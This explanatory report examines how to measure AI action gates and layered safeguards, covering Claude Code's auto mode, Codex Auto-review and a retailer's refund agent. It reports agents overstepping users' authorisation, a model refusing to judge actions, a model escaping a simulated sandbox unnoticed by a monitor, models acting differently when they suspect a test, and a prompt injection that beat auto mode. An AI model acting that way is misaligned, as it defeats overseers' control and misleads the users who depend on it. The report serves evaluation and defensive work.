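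Yang expresses such results as the number of independent layers that would give the same joint miss rate. The pair of models was equivalent to about 1.3 independent layers, and the patterns combined with a model were equivalent to about two. This favours combining a gate with a fixed rule over adding a second gate.

The comparison has limits that matter to the retailer. Only seven actions got past both layers, so the interval for the joint miss rate runs from about 0.5% to 2.6%. The patterns missed 52.9% of a set of actions from areas they did not target, and their failures there overlapped more with the models' failures. The test also used no adaptive attacks. Yang warns against treating the result as protection from an attacker who knows the patterns, because that attacker can write an action that matches none of them.

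A layer's accuracy on its own was also a poor predictor of what it added to the other layers. Extra patterns for cloud services cut the pattern layer's misses by a fifth, but the models in the stacks Yang tested already caught every additional action. A crude list of 50 patterns missed 85.7% of harmful actions but caught a few that three models together had let through. The retailer should therefore judge a new layer by the bypasses it removes from the existing system.

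Improving two gates in the same way can make their failures more alike. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* examines this trade-off for separately written programs, where testing makes each version more reliable but may make them more alike. If the retailer trains both gates on the same list of attacks, each will probably improve, but the attacks that neither gate handles will make up a larger share of the remaining failures.

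Some of the overlap may occur because some attacks are harder than others. Yang could attribute between 31.8% and 61.8% of the overlap between models to difficulty, depending on the method of calculation, so the data do not settle the cause. The retailer can measure the joint rate without knowing the cause, but the cause affects the remedy. A gate from another vendor might help if both current gates have learned the same mistake, but it will help less if the conversation contains too little evidence for any model to judge.

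### Testing the layers together and one at a time

Testing gates separately can make a system look far safer than anyone has shown it to be. Suppose the retailer tests two gates on 300 attacks each and finds no misses. Each gate's miss rate then has an upper limit of about 1%, and multiplying the two limits gives 0.01% for the pair. Demonstrating that rate directly would take about 30,000 attacks on the two gates together. The retailer's 600 separate tests don't support that figure, because they didn't measure how often the same attack gets past both gates. The retailer can conclude only that the joint miss rate is below about 1%, since any attack that gets past both gates must get past each one.

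Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no practical experiment can justify the assumption of independence at very low failure rates, and that other arguments for it are too weak to replace experimental evidence.

*How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) shows that testers can also confuse three different measurements. The first is whether attackers can achieve the same harmful goals against each layer, using a different attack each time. The second is how often two layers fail on the same attack. The third is how many times attackers succeed when they are free to attack the assembled system however they like. The result of one measurement doesn't determine the result of another. For example, a lie about a missing parcel might get past each of two layers, but only when worded so differently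 for each that no single message gets past both.

The researchers put seven safeguards around Vicuna-7B, an older open model. Wherever the data were precise enough to tell, attackers beat the assembled system more often than the safeguards' separate results implied. The system also raised false alarms on 83% of a set of harmless but sensitive-looking requests, rather than the expected 60%. The results also depended on the attacker. The best safeguard, a guard model, cut the success rate of one automated attack from 74% to 3%, but let through 19% of a different attack with a much smaller budget.

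The retailer therefore needs to test its layers both separately and together. In a test environment, the gate and the hard rule can each record a decision on the same 200 harmful payments without enforcing it. The retailer can then work out which payments would have gone out with the gate alone, the rule alone, and both together. The gate figures below match the first test, and the figure for the rule alone is invented.

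| Gate | Hard rule | Wrongful payments out of 200 |
|---|---|---:|
| Off | Off | 200 |
| On | Off | 20 |
| Off | On | 20 |
| On | On | 5 |

Each layer lets through 10% on its own, so we would expect two wrongful payments if the layers failed independently, but five would have gone out. This is probably because a modest refund to the customer's own card resembles an ordinary refund, so it passes the gate, and it is also within the cap. The next layer should target those refunds, perhaps by checking the warehouse's record of what the customer returned.

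Recorded decisions are enough for a fixed list of attacks, but not for attackers who adapt, because they will change the story if the gate refuses them and the amount if they meet only the cap. These attackers have to face the whole system with every layer enforcing its decisions, and the bypass rate in the retailer's claim should come from that test. Honest requests should also go through the whole system, because two gates that each block 1% of them can block up to 2% together, which would exceed the retailer's limit on false alarms.

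Running adaptive attackers with one layer off measures how much the retailer would lose during an outage of that layer. If the gate fails on a Saturday night and the agent keeps paying refunds, the hard rule will be the only protection until Monday. If the test shows that attackers can take thousands of dollars in $499 refunds under those conditions, the retailer can decide in advance to stop the agent from paying refunds whenever the gate is down.

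## Two coding-agent gates and their published figures

Two widely used coding agents can now let a model approve actions that users once had to approve. Claude Code has auto mode, which Anthropic described in March 2026, and OpenAI's Codex has Auto-review, which followed in April. Both are action gates like the retailer's. Published miss rates for auto mode alone range from 5.7% to 81%.

Many people now depend on these gates without having chosen them. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), new sessions on most paid individual and team plans started in auto mode from August 14. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) lists auto mode as the starting mode on every plan from version 2.1.283.

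### What each gate reviews

In auto mode, fixed rules settle most actions first. Claude Code always allows tools that only read or search, and it follows narrow permissions set by the user, such as one for running a code formatter. It suspends very broad permissions, such as one to run any Python program, because they would let the most dangerous commands skip the gate. It also lets the agent edit files inside the project folder without review, because developers can check the edits in their version history. Everything else, including shell commands (text instructions to the operating system) and web requests, goes to a classifier.

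The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that the agent can't persuade the classifier to approve an action, and removes tool results because an attacker may have planted instructions in them. As a result, if a user says "cancel my job" and the agent picks job abc123, the classifier can't check whether that job belongs to the user. A separate probe scans tool results and warns the agent about suspicious ones.

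After a block, the agent can look for a safer way to do the task. If it reaches three denials in a row or twenty in total and no user is present to take over, the program ends. Auto mode also has "hard deny" rules for actions that the classifier should never approve, such as sending secrets outside the company. These rules are not fully deterministic, because a model still has to recognise that an action breaks one.

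Codex relies on its sandbox first. The agent can normally read files, edit certain folders and run local commands without network access. A second Codex agent reviews only requests to go beyond those limits, according to OpenAI's *Auto-review*. It reads the user's messages, the main agent's visible updates, and the tool calls and their results, and it can run read-only checks. Codex interrupts the main agent after three denials in a row, or ten in the last 50 reviews.

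The Codex reviewer therefore has more evidence than Claude Code's classifier, but it also reads more text that an attacker could have written. In both products, an agent may be able to damage files it is allowed to edit without triggering a review.

### Auto mode's results side by side

The first three rows below come from Anthropic's March article and the next three from its August one. The last row comes from *Measuring the Permission Gate*, in which Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) ran an independent test using AmPermBench, a benchmark they built.

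| Population | Unit counted | Result | 95% interval |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Real overreach in Anthropic employees' sessions | Misses among 52 actions | 17% | about 8% to 30% |
| Synthetic data leaks | Misses among 1,000 attempts | 5.7% | 4% to 7% |
| Anthropic employees' ordinary use | False alarms among 10,000 tool calls | 0.4% | 0.3% to 0.5% |
| Clearly dangerous commands, reviewed by auto mode | Misses among 1,053 commands | 11% | 9% to 13% |
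| The same commands, reviewed by people | Misses among 1,053 testers | 86% | 84% to 88% |
| Apollo Research's synthetic attacks, before and after changes | Misses; number of attacks not given | 12%, then 7% | unknown |
| Ambiguous maintenance requests (AmPermBench) | Misses among 142 out-of-scope actions | 81% | 74% to 87% |

The last interval comes from Ji and colleagues and accounts for the fact that one request can produce several actions. The other intervals use the exact binomial method and treat every case as independent, so they are probably too narrow.

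The 17%, which Anthropic calls "the honest number", is the result closest to everyday overreach but also the least precise. Nine misses in 52 would give 17%, but Anthropic doesn't publish the count. It reports 6.6% for the classifier's first stage alone, which would be 3.4 actions out of 52, so these figures may be averages over repeated runs.

The 52 actions came from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards, so the set leaves out overreach that nobody noticed. Anthropic also used this set to tune the first stage and to decide what the classifier should read, so it was not held out. The miss rate on new cases of the same kind could well be higher than 17%.

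The classifier did better on synthetic leaks, even though many of them were disguised. This is probably because sending a password to a stranger's server is wrong whatever the user asked for, while whether an action is overreach depends on what the user agreed to. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user who asks the agent to "clean up" a proposed code change has not agreed to let it overwrite the project's shared history.

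The gate with the 0.4% false alarm rate has two stages. The first gives a quick yes or no and leans towards blocking, and the second reasons about whatever the first flags. The first stage alone would block 8.5% of harmless calls. Adding the second cut this to 0.4%, but raised the miss rate from 6.6% to 17% on real overreach and from 1.8% to 5.7% on leaks. Even at 0.4%, a session with 200 harmless calls has about a 55% chance of at least one false alarm if errors are independent, so it helps that the agent can carry on after a block.

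The fall from 12% to 7% followed a two-week test by Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, which inserted synthetic attacks into real coding sessions. Anthropic saw some of the successful attacks and strengthened the classifier. Apollo then tested the new version on attacks Anthropic had never seen. It caught about half of the attacks the old version had missed, and missed about 2% of those the old version had caught.

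The published 7% miss rate covers both attacks Anthropic had seen and attacks it had not. If the old version also missed 12% of the unseen attacks, the new one would miss about 7.8% of them (half of 12%, plus 2% of 88%). So most of the improvement seems to carry over to new attacks of the kinds Apollo wrote. Anthropic warns against reading the 7% as a miss rate for real traffic.

### How a gate can miss 81%

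AmPermBench has 128 requests for routine maintenance: deleting old branches (separate lines of work in a code project), cancelling jobs, restarting services and deleting stored files. Most are vague about what the agent may touch, and things the user may change are alongside very similar things that belong to someone else. Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6 attempted 253 actions that changed something. Of these, 142 were out of scope, and 115 of the 142 went ahead.

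More than a third of all the state-changing actions, 93 of 253 (36.8%), were file edits that never reached the classifier. Among the out-of-scope actions, 51 avoided it in this way. The classifier saw the other 91 and approved 64 of them, a miss rate of 70.3%. Combining coverage with the gate's miss rate gives the total:

51/142 + (91/142 × 64/91) = 115/142 = 81%

Ji and colleagues treat the exempt file edits as their most important finding. Even with a perfect classifier, the gate would have missed 36% of harmful actions, because they never reach the classifier. But halving that share would reduce the overall miss rate only to about 76%, whereas halving the classifier's own miss rate would reduce it to about 58%.

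The size of the coverage gap also depends on the test environment. The project folder contained files that controlled live jobs and stored data, and the agent often edited those files when it could not find the usual command. In an ordinary software project, the same kind of edit would change source code, and the developer could undo it.

Ji and colleagues say that their result does not contradict Anthropic's 17%. Theirs is a stress test of ambiguous requests, while Anthropic's cases came from ordinary work. One gate could produce both results. As an illustration, a gate that missed 5.7% of clear cases and 70.3% of ambiguous ones would miss 17% of a set in which slightly more than one case in six was ambiguous.

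False alarms rose as well. Auto mode blocked 22 of the 111 permitted actions in AmPermBench, or 19.8%. A different threshold can't explain why both kinds of error increased, so the cases were probably harder.

The result still matters to users because some of the requests are ordinary. Anthropic says auto mode should, for example, block an agent from deleting remote branches after a vague request to "clean up old branches". In AmPermBench's branch-cleaning tasks, 17 of 22 out-of-scope actions went ahead.

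The labels are also somewhat uncertain. Claude Opus decided which actions were out of scope, and a human checker agreed with it on 44 of 50. Reversing the six disputed labels lowers the miss rate only to 79.6%, but a similar error rate across all 253 actions would make about 30 labels wrong. Even that many errors could not lower the miss rate from 81% to near 17%.

### Rules that nobody had stated

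In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran the same 128 tasks in November on newer versions of Claude Code and Codex, and on Qwen Code. Claude Code's gate missed 13 of 24 out-of-scope actions (54%), Codex's missed 78 of 84 (93%) and Qwen Code's missed 28 of 35 (80%). These rates cover only actions submitted to the gate, so the comparable earlier figure for Claude Code is 70.3%, not 81%.

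That comparison doesn't show that Claude Code's gate improved. With 24 actions, the interval runs from about 33% to 74%. When the researchers submitted the same 24 actions again, the gate missed 10 the first time and 16 the second. The results also don't support a ranking of the three products, because each gate judged its own agent's actions.

The study's main contribution is an explanation for the misses. Of the 143 out-of-scope actions across the three products, 132 broke rules that appeared neither in the user's request nor in anything the agent had read, so a gate had no way to apply them. For instance, the user might ask the agent to delete old files, while the benchmark's answer key allows it to delete only the user's own.

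The researchers then added the missing rule to each request and submitted the same actions again.

| Gate | Misses, original request | Misses, rule stated | False alarms, original → stated |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% → 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20% to 26% | 10% → 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% → 2% |

Both kinds of error fell, which changing the threshold could not have achieved. Giving the gates stronger models did not reliably help. Claude Code's misses fell from 10 to 1 with Claude Opus 5.5, but only because the model refused to judge any of the actions that reached the second stage, and Claude Code treats a refusal as a block. In a separate benchmark, false alarms rose from 23 to 134 out of 224 harmless actions.

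Stating the rules also changed what the agents tried to do. In 384 complete reruns, none of the three agents proposed an out-of-scope action, so the gates had nothing to catch. The rules came from the answer key and were complete, but real users rarely give complete instructions. Still, the retailer could write down a rule, such as requiring a return within 30 days for a refund, and give it to both the agent and the gate.

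Some errors remained after the rules were clear. In one run, the Codex reviewer rated 30 actions as poorly authorised but only medium in risk, and approved 16 of them. For nearly all of those 16, its reasons included the action being small, limited or reversible. Yang and colleagues conclude that a gate also needs a rule for what to do when an action is unauthorised but looks harmless.

### No successes in 720 attempts

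In the best-known result for auto mode, none of 720 prompt-injection attempts succeeded. Trajectory Labs, a testing company that Anthropic had hired, wrote 72 scenarios that Anthropic could not see and ran each ten times against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5.

The 95% upper limit on each model's bypass rate is 0.4% if all 720 runs were independent, and about 4% if each scenario's ten runs always gave the same result. The published figures don't show which assumption is closer to the truth, so 4% is the safer limit to use.

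Trajectory Labs had optimised the attacks against Claude Opus 4.7, an older model, and did not adapt them to the models in the test. Neither limit therefore covers an attacker who studies the current system.

The test also provides little information about the gate, because attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average even with permission checks turned off. For three models with 720 attempts each, that would be about two successes in 2,160, so the low success rate is mostly due to the models themselves.

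The same scenarios do show an effect for Codex. When it ran GPT-5.6 Sol, attacks succeeded in 19.03% of attempts with full access and 5.83% with Auto-review. If there were 720 attempts in each mode, successes fell from 137 to 42. Auto-review seems to have stopped about two-thirds of the attacks that would otherwise have worked, although the 42 successes could come from as few as five scenarios. Anthropic notes that OpenAI had released a newer version of Auto-review by the time the results appeared, and cautions that the test used a purpose-built browser connection without the safeguards in either company's own browser extension.

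In August 2026 the security researcher Johann Rehberger, writing as wunderwuzzi, tested an attack outside that set against Opus 5 in auto mode. The post, *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* (2026), gives a success rate of 60% to 80% on a small sample. *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* lists the counts behind that range, which include 3 of 5 runs for the attack and 3 of 5 and 4 of 5 for two versions of a variant.

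The exact interval for 3 successes in 5 runs is about 15% to 95%. It measures how reliably one known attack works, not the share of all attacks that work. Rehberger looked for an attack that would succeed, and described the results as "representative for a motivated attack, but not comprehensive", according to The Next Web's *A researcher hijacked Claude Code*. Even so, one repeatable success shows that 0 of 720 does not mean auto mode is immune to prompt injection.

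According to Rehberger, Anthropic replied that auto mode is a convenience feature with a "best-effort classifier" and doesn't guarantee security. That is a reasonable description of a gate, but many readers would expect much stronger protection after seeing a chart showing 0.00%.

### Anthropic's case for a human comparison

Anthropic argues that the fair comparison is with how people respond when Claude Code asks for permission. They approve 97% of requests. Most of those requests are probably harmless, so the approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless. To find out, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for what they understood to be a coding study. Partway through each session, the software replaced one permission request with one for a clearly dangerous command, which would not actually run.

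The testers blocked 143 of these commands (13.6%), and auto mode blocked 937 (89%). The testers' block rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. The testers and auto mode both missed 110 of the commands, so a second check by these testers would have caught only six of the 116 that auto mode let through.

This is good evidence that routine clicking is a poor safeguard, but the exact gap is less certain. The testers worked in a supplied environment, where a mistake could not destroy anything of their own, and they might have been more careful at work. Anthropic doesn't say how many different commands it used, and if there were only a few dozen, the interval around auto mode's 11% is too narrow. The commands were also clearly dangerous, so the experiment doesn't show whether the testers or auto mode would do better on the ambiguous requests in AmPermBench.

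Claude Code's manual mode asks before modifying files, while its auto mode allows edits inside the project folder. In manual mode, a person would have had the chance to stop the 51 harmful edits that never reached the classifier, though the experiment suggests that many people would have approved them.

Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode. Users chose their own modes, so the difference may partly reflect a preference for manual approval among people doing riskier work. The percentages cover only flagged sessions, so they don't show how often harm occurs in either mode overall.

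A lower miss rate doesn't necessarily mean less total harm. Auto mode lets an agent work longer without interruption, and Anthropic reports that Team and Enterprise users who adopted it submit about 25% more code changes. If the agent attempts more harmful actions because it does more work, that offsets some of the benefit, but the increase would have to be very large to cancel out the difference between 86% and 11%.

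A gate that misses 17% of overreach is a clear improvement for someone who lets the agent run without checks. But Anthropic's March article calls it "arguably a regression" for someone who reads every request carefully, and the August article still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. The retailer could likewise compare its clerks with its gate by giving both the same refund requests, including some dishonest ones.

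### OpenAI's figures for Auto-review

In *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) report recall from OpenAI's own tests. Recall is the share of harmful cases that the reviewer denies, so the miss rate is 100% minus recall.

| Test | Recall | Miss rate |
|---|---:|---:|
| Synthetic overreach | 90.3% | 9.7% |
| Synthetic prompt injection, three categories | 99.3% | 0.7% |
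| Synthetic prompt injection, all categories | 90.2% | 9.8% |
| MonitoringBench (hard version) | 96.1% | 3.9% |

The number of cases is missing for every row, so readers can't calculate confidence intervals. OpenAI's lower figure for overreach (9.7%, against 17% for Anthropic's auto mode) may not mean its gate is better, because OpenAI used synthetic cases and Anthropic used real ones. The newer Codex gate missed 93% on the ambiguous requests that Yang and colleagues used.

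The headline result for prompt injection covers only attacks that run an attacker's code, steal secrets or upload data. A footnote gives the miss rate for all categories, including destructive deletions and data tampering, and it is 14 times as high. Trębacz and colleagues explain that the reviewer mostly allowed these extra cases because they were not serious enough, and that researchers often agreed with its decisions. If so, some of the cases should not have counted as harmful. But removing whole categories also removes any serious attacks in them, and Trębacz and colleagues don't say whether OpenAI chose the three categories before seeing the results.

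The MonitoringBench figure uses a different unit, the whole sequence of actions. A sequence counts as a success if the reviewer would reject any action in it, even if the reviewer rejects a harmless step and approves the harmful one.

OpenAI's usability figures depend on their denominators too. The reviewer approved 99.1% of requests that employees had approved. The 0.9% it denied are false alarms only if the employees were right to approve them, and Anthropic's experiment gives some reason to doubt that. OpenAI also reports an approval rate of 99.93% for all actions, most of which never reached the reviewer. In its illustrative example of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stay inside the sandbox and the reviewer denies seven of the other 720. Those seven denials are about 1% of the reviewed actions and 0.07% of all actions.

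Trębacz and colleagues write that Auto-review "should not be treated as a guarantee of security". People and automated attackers had already misled it into approving commands. The researchers add that it does not protect against a model that deliberately hides its aims, since such a model could make a harmful request look innocent or do its damage inside the sandbox.

### Questions to ask of a results table

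Most of the problems above are visible to a reader who knows what to look for. Before relying on a published rate for a gate, it is worth asking:

- Where did the cases come from, and did the developers use them while building or tuning the gate?
- Is the unit an action, an attempt, a scenario or a whole session?
- How many cases were there, and how many were repeats of the same one?
- Does the denominator include harmful actions that never reached the gate?
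- Who decided which actions were harmful, and did the gate have the information that decision required?
- How often did the same gate, at the same settings, block harmless cases of similar difficulty?
- How often did the attacks succeed with the gate switched off?
- Could the attackers adapt to the version in the test, and is that version still in use?
- Did the testers choose the headline categories before they saw the results?
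- Would the alternative be no review at all, a careful reviewer, or somebody approving their fiftieth request of the day?

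## What a one-time release test can and cannot show

A release test is one that a system must pass once before its owner deploys it. The retailer's test allows at most 0.1% of hostile conversations to end in a refund the retailer does not owe, and allows the gate to block at most 1% of honest requests. A pass would be good evidence about the version the testers attacked, but weaker evidence about whatever version customers are using six months later.

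### The case for testing before release

The main advantage of a release test is that it can find problems before the system goes live. The early version of the refund agent had a weighted bypass rate of 4.5%. At 10,000 hostile conversations a year, that would mean about 450 wrongful payments, or $135,000 if each is for $300. The testers found the problem with 600 attacks in a test environment. Monitoring customers' conversations would probably have found it too, but only after the retailer had started losing money.

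Stopping a release is also easier before the launch. Once the agent is running, the clerks who used to handle refunds have moved to other work, and switching it off leaves customers waiting. Managers who agree on a limit beforehand have to decide how many wrongful payments they will accept. If one of them has to sign the result, it is clear later who approved the release and what they knew.

Release tests also catch regressions, which are changes that break something that used to work. Old attacks are fine for this because the testers are comparing two versions of the agent rather than estimating its bypass rate.

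### What official texts and developers require

The AI Security Institute (AISI) makes planning for later tests part of the release decision. In the second step of its five-step process, developers list their safeguards, including maintenance safeguards that keep the others effective over time. They then gather evidence, which third parties either collect or assess, and write a plan for regular reassessment. In the last step, they decide whether the evidence and the plan together are sufficient, so good test results would not be enough without a plan to repeat the tests.

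The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary way for companies to comply with the AI Act. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* covers only providers of the most advanced models, and its chairs expected there to be about 5 to 15 such providers, so it doesn't apply to a retailer's refund agent. The Act's rules for these providers are compulsory, and the AI Office has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

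Companies that sign the code must assess a model fully before placing it on the market, and may proceed only if they find its risks acceptable. They define the criteria for acceptable risk in advance and add a safety margin, partly in case someone gets around the safeguards. Tests of the safeguards must include attacks such as jailbreaks, and testers must be at least as good as the relevant attackers at drawing out the model's abilities. But the chapter sets no tolerated failure rate, number of attempts or confidence level. It accepts a risk estimate as simple as "moderate", so a company could apparently comply without calculating a bypass rate.

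The chapter is more specific about when an assessment goes out of date. Companies must list the foreseeable conditions under which their justification would no longer hold. They must update their report if one of these occurs, or if something else seriously undermines the justification, such as further training, new tools, a near miss or a better test method. If a company deliberately changes a model in a way that calls for an update, it must finish the new assessment before releasing the change. Companies must also send the AI Office an updated report on their most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions, such as when the model hasn't changed.

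Developers also have their own frameworks. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) assessed 12 of them against 65 criteria, and note that new laws increasingly treat these documents as a way to hold companies to account. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Treatment* (2025), Anthropic's triggers in November 2025 required full testing of a model after a fourfold increase in effective compute (computing power adjusted for better training methods) or six months of fine-tuning.

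Those triggers make sense for tracking what a model can do, but a new classifier or fallback rule would not set them off. Claude Opus 5's worse results with a fallback model suggest that such a change can matter a great deal.

Outside review adds accountability, but the developer often controls what the reviewers see. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), of the evaluation organisation METR, based their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* only on Anthropic's own report. Anthropic could veto or redact the review but did neither, and METR expects different terms in future.

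### How often a bad system passes

Suppose a firm releases any system that blocks all 100 attacks in a test. A system with a true bypass rate of 2% passes with probability 0.98^100, or 13.3%. If the firm runs the test ten times, with 100 new attacks each time and without improving the system, the chance of at least one pass is 1 − (1 − 0.133)^10, or 76%.

| True bypass rate | Chance of passing once | Chance of at least one pass in ten tries |
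|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.1% | 90% | almost 100% |
| 0.5% | 61% | almost 100% |
| 1% | 37% | 99% |
| 2% | 13% | 76% |
| 5% | 0.6% | 6% |

If a team tests a new version every week and releases the first one that passes, but its changes make no real difference, it is in effect retesting the same guardrail until it passes.

According to the table, a quick regression test of 100 attacks will almost certainly reveal a change that raises the bypass rate to 5%, but will miss a rise to 0.5% in 61% of cases.

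A firm can allow retries if it makes each test larger. The usual method divides the 5% chance of error among the permitted tests. To support the retailer's 0.1% limit, a single test needs 2,995 attempts without a bypass. If the firm allows two tests, each needs 3,688, and if it allows ten, each needs 5,296.

### Tuning against the same attacks

Those numbers apply only if every try uses new attacks. Reusing old attacks takes less work, but the result gradually stops measuring how the system handles other attacks.

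The early version of the refund agent failed on 23 of 600 attacks. Suppose the builders read those 23 conversations and write a narrow patch for each. On the next run, the agent passes all 600, and the formula for tests without failures gives an upper limit of 0.5% on the failure rate. But if each patch stops only close copies of one attack, the true failure rate is still about 4.5%.

Keeping the attacks secret doesn't fully solve the problem, because scores also leak information. Suppose the builders try 100 versions of a gate on the same 200 harmful payments and see only how many each version misses. If every version has a true miss rate of 10% and their errors are unrelated, the best version will typically miss about 10 payments, or 5%. This lower rate is due to luck, and a new set of payments would show about 10% again.

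The most reliable remedy is to use a fresh held-out set for each release test. Used attacks can then go into the regression set, which the builders may study as much as they like.

In *The reusable holdout*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) proposed a way to reuse the same held-out data. Developers send each version to a program that scores it on both the practice data and the held-out data. If the scores are close, the program returns only the practice score, so the developers learn very little about the held-out data. If the gap exceeds a threshold, the program returns the held-out score with some random noise added, which it can do only a fixed number of times. Developers can therefore test many versions, as long as few of them reveal overfitting.

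In one of their simulations, the labels were random, so no classifier could really be more than 50% accurate. When the researchers repeatedly used an ordinary held-out set to choose the classifier's inputs, the classifier appeared to be more than 60% accurate. With the reusable method, its reported accuracy stayed near 50%.

The retailer could use this method during development, but not for its final test. The method's error is roughly 1/√*n*, or about 2 percentage points for 3,000 attacks, which is far too large to test a limit of 0.1%. It also assumes that the practice and held-out attacks come from the same population. The builders practised on only four of the six families, so the two scores would differ even without overfitting, and the budget would soon run out.

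### What a clean test predicts

Even a single test with new attacks gives limited assurance. *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) examined how hard it is to show that software almost never fails. Littlewood and Strigini recall in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011) that their discussions began with a requirement of less than one failure in a billion hours for some safety-critical systems. A billion hours is about 114,000 years, so nobody can test one system for that long.

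The difficulty is easiest to see as a forecast. Suppose that before the test, the retailer considers every bypass rate from 0% to 100% equally likely, which statisticians call a uniform prior. After *n* attempts without a bypass, Bayes' rule weights each rate *p* in proportion to (1 − *p*)^*n*. Averaging the chance of *m* more clean attempts, (1 − *p*)^*m*, with these weights gives:

Chance of *m* more clean attempts = (*n* + 1) / (*n* + *m* + 1)

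If *m* equals *n*, this probability is slightly more than one half. A system that has survived 3,000 attempts has about an even chance of surviving another 3,000, and a system that has survived three million has about the same chance of surviving another three million.

After 2,995 clean attempts, the refund agent has an estimated 23% chance of getting through the 10,000 hostile conversations expected in a year without a bypass. Raising that chance to 95% would take about 190,000 clean attempts. The retailer accepts up to ten wrongful payments, however, and the same assumptions give a 94% chance of staying within that number. This limit on what the test can show matters far more for a system that must never fail, such as one that guards instructions for making a weapon.

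The uniform prior is questionable because it treats a 90% failure rate as no less likely than a 1% rate, and few people would build a gate if they believed that. Another common choice, the Jeffreys prior, gives more weight to rates near 0% and 100%, and raises the chance of another clean run of the same length from 50% to about 71%.

Believing that the system might be perfect makes a much bigger difference. Someone who starts out 50% sure that it never fails, and spreads the other 50% evenly over all failure rates, will be 99% sure that it never fails after just 100 clean attempts. Most of that confidence comes from the initial belief. Starting with that belief may be reasonable for the hard rule, because testers can prove some of its properties or check every case. There is no good reason to do so for a gate, because a gate can err on any input.

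Engineers in other fields accept this limit. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* points out that IEC 61508, an international safety standard, recommends statistical testing of software but says it can hardly demonstrate extremely high reliability.

### What changes after release

The forecast of an even chance assumes that nothing changes, but the supplier of the main model may replace it, and the builders may relax the gate's threshold after complaints. A new tool for issuing gift cards would create another way to pay out money. A manager might add a rule that loyal customers don't need to send photographs, and the gate would then approve claims it used to flag.

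Attackers' methods also change. In October 2024, AISI listed new ways to circumvent safeguards among the outside developments that can affect what a model enables people to do. A method may also turn up soon after a test finds no successful attack, as Rehberger's did after 720 failed attempts on Claude Code.

A gate can become less effective even if nobody changes it. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) track the properties that let a monitor catch an AI agent doing something undesirable. They find that many of these properties are weakening, some faster than expected.

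*AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技, describes an AISI experiment in which researchers asked models to break out of a simulated sandbox while a monitor checked their actions but not their written reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, a pre-release Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without triggering an alarm in 45% of the attempts it carried out, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. It refused to try in 64% of runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs. AISI tested the model with its safeguards off, and the figures don't show how often it would try to escape without being asked. The increase over earlier models suggests that a firm should retest its gate when it upgrades the agent, even if the gate stays the same.

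Small risks from frequent changes add up. If something changes every week, and each change independently has a 2% chance of pushing the refund agent's bypass rate above the limit, there is a 41% chance that at least one will do so within 26 weeks.

### Agents that suspect a test

An agent may detect that it is being tested when testers examine its own conduct, such as whether it oversteps a user's instructions. 凤凰网科技 reports that in one of the pre-release tests covered by AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was under evaluation in 96% of cases.

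An agent can consider that it might be in a test and still behave as it normally would. Anthropic therefore had a model judge search readouts of Mythos 5.2's internal activity for evidence that awareness of a test had shaped a real choice. The judge found such evidence in 43% of audit transcripts, up from 32% for Opus 5, according to cheema (2026) in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*. The post objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of in which direction, or by how much, this awareness changed the model's behaviour.

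A larger test may not settle the question. Suppose the retailer runs 1,000 harmless tasks, and its agent suspects a test in 960 of them. The agent oversteps its instructions in 5 of those 960 runs (0.5%) and in 2 of the other 40 (5%). The overall rate is 0.7%, but the rate in real use could be closer to 5% if the agent rarely suspects a test there. The 5% figure is uncertain because it comes from only 40 runs (the 95% interval is roughly 0.6% to 17%), and those runs may have differed from the rest in other ways. The retailer would do better to build more realistic tasks from past customer conversations and check whether the agent suspects a test less often.

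### A pass rule with an expiry date

The retailer decides to allow one retest with new attacks, so each test has to support its limits with 97.5% confidence. The agent passes if at most 5 of 11,700 independent hostile conversations end in a refund the firm doesn't owe, no payment breaks the hard rule, and the false alarm rate meets its 1% limit at the same confidence. The testers draw the attacks in the expected proportions from a set the builders have never seen. An agent with a true bypass rate of 0.05%, half the limit, has a 47% chance of passing the bypass part of the first test and a 72% chance of passing that part in at least one of the two tests.

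That is a lot of testing for a $300 refund. The retailer could test less by lowering the payment cap to $100 and sending larger refunds to a clerk. It could then accept 50 wrongful payments a year for the same maximum loss of $5,000. This would raise the tolerated rate to 0.5% and cut the test to about 2,340 conversations.

Whichever cap it chooses, the pass expires after six months, or earlier if one of these things happens:

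| Event | What the retailer does |
|---|---|
| A planned change to a model, prompt, threshold, tool or refund rule | Completes a new release test before the change goes live |
| The supplier changes a model without warning | Sends refunds to clerks until the agent passes again |
| Someone publishes a new attack method | Tests it within a week, and runs a full retest if it works |
| A payment breaks the hard rule | Stops all automatic payments and looks for the cause |
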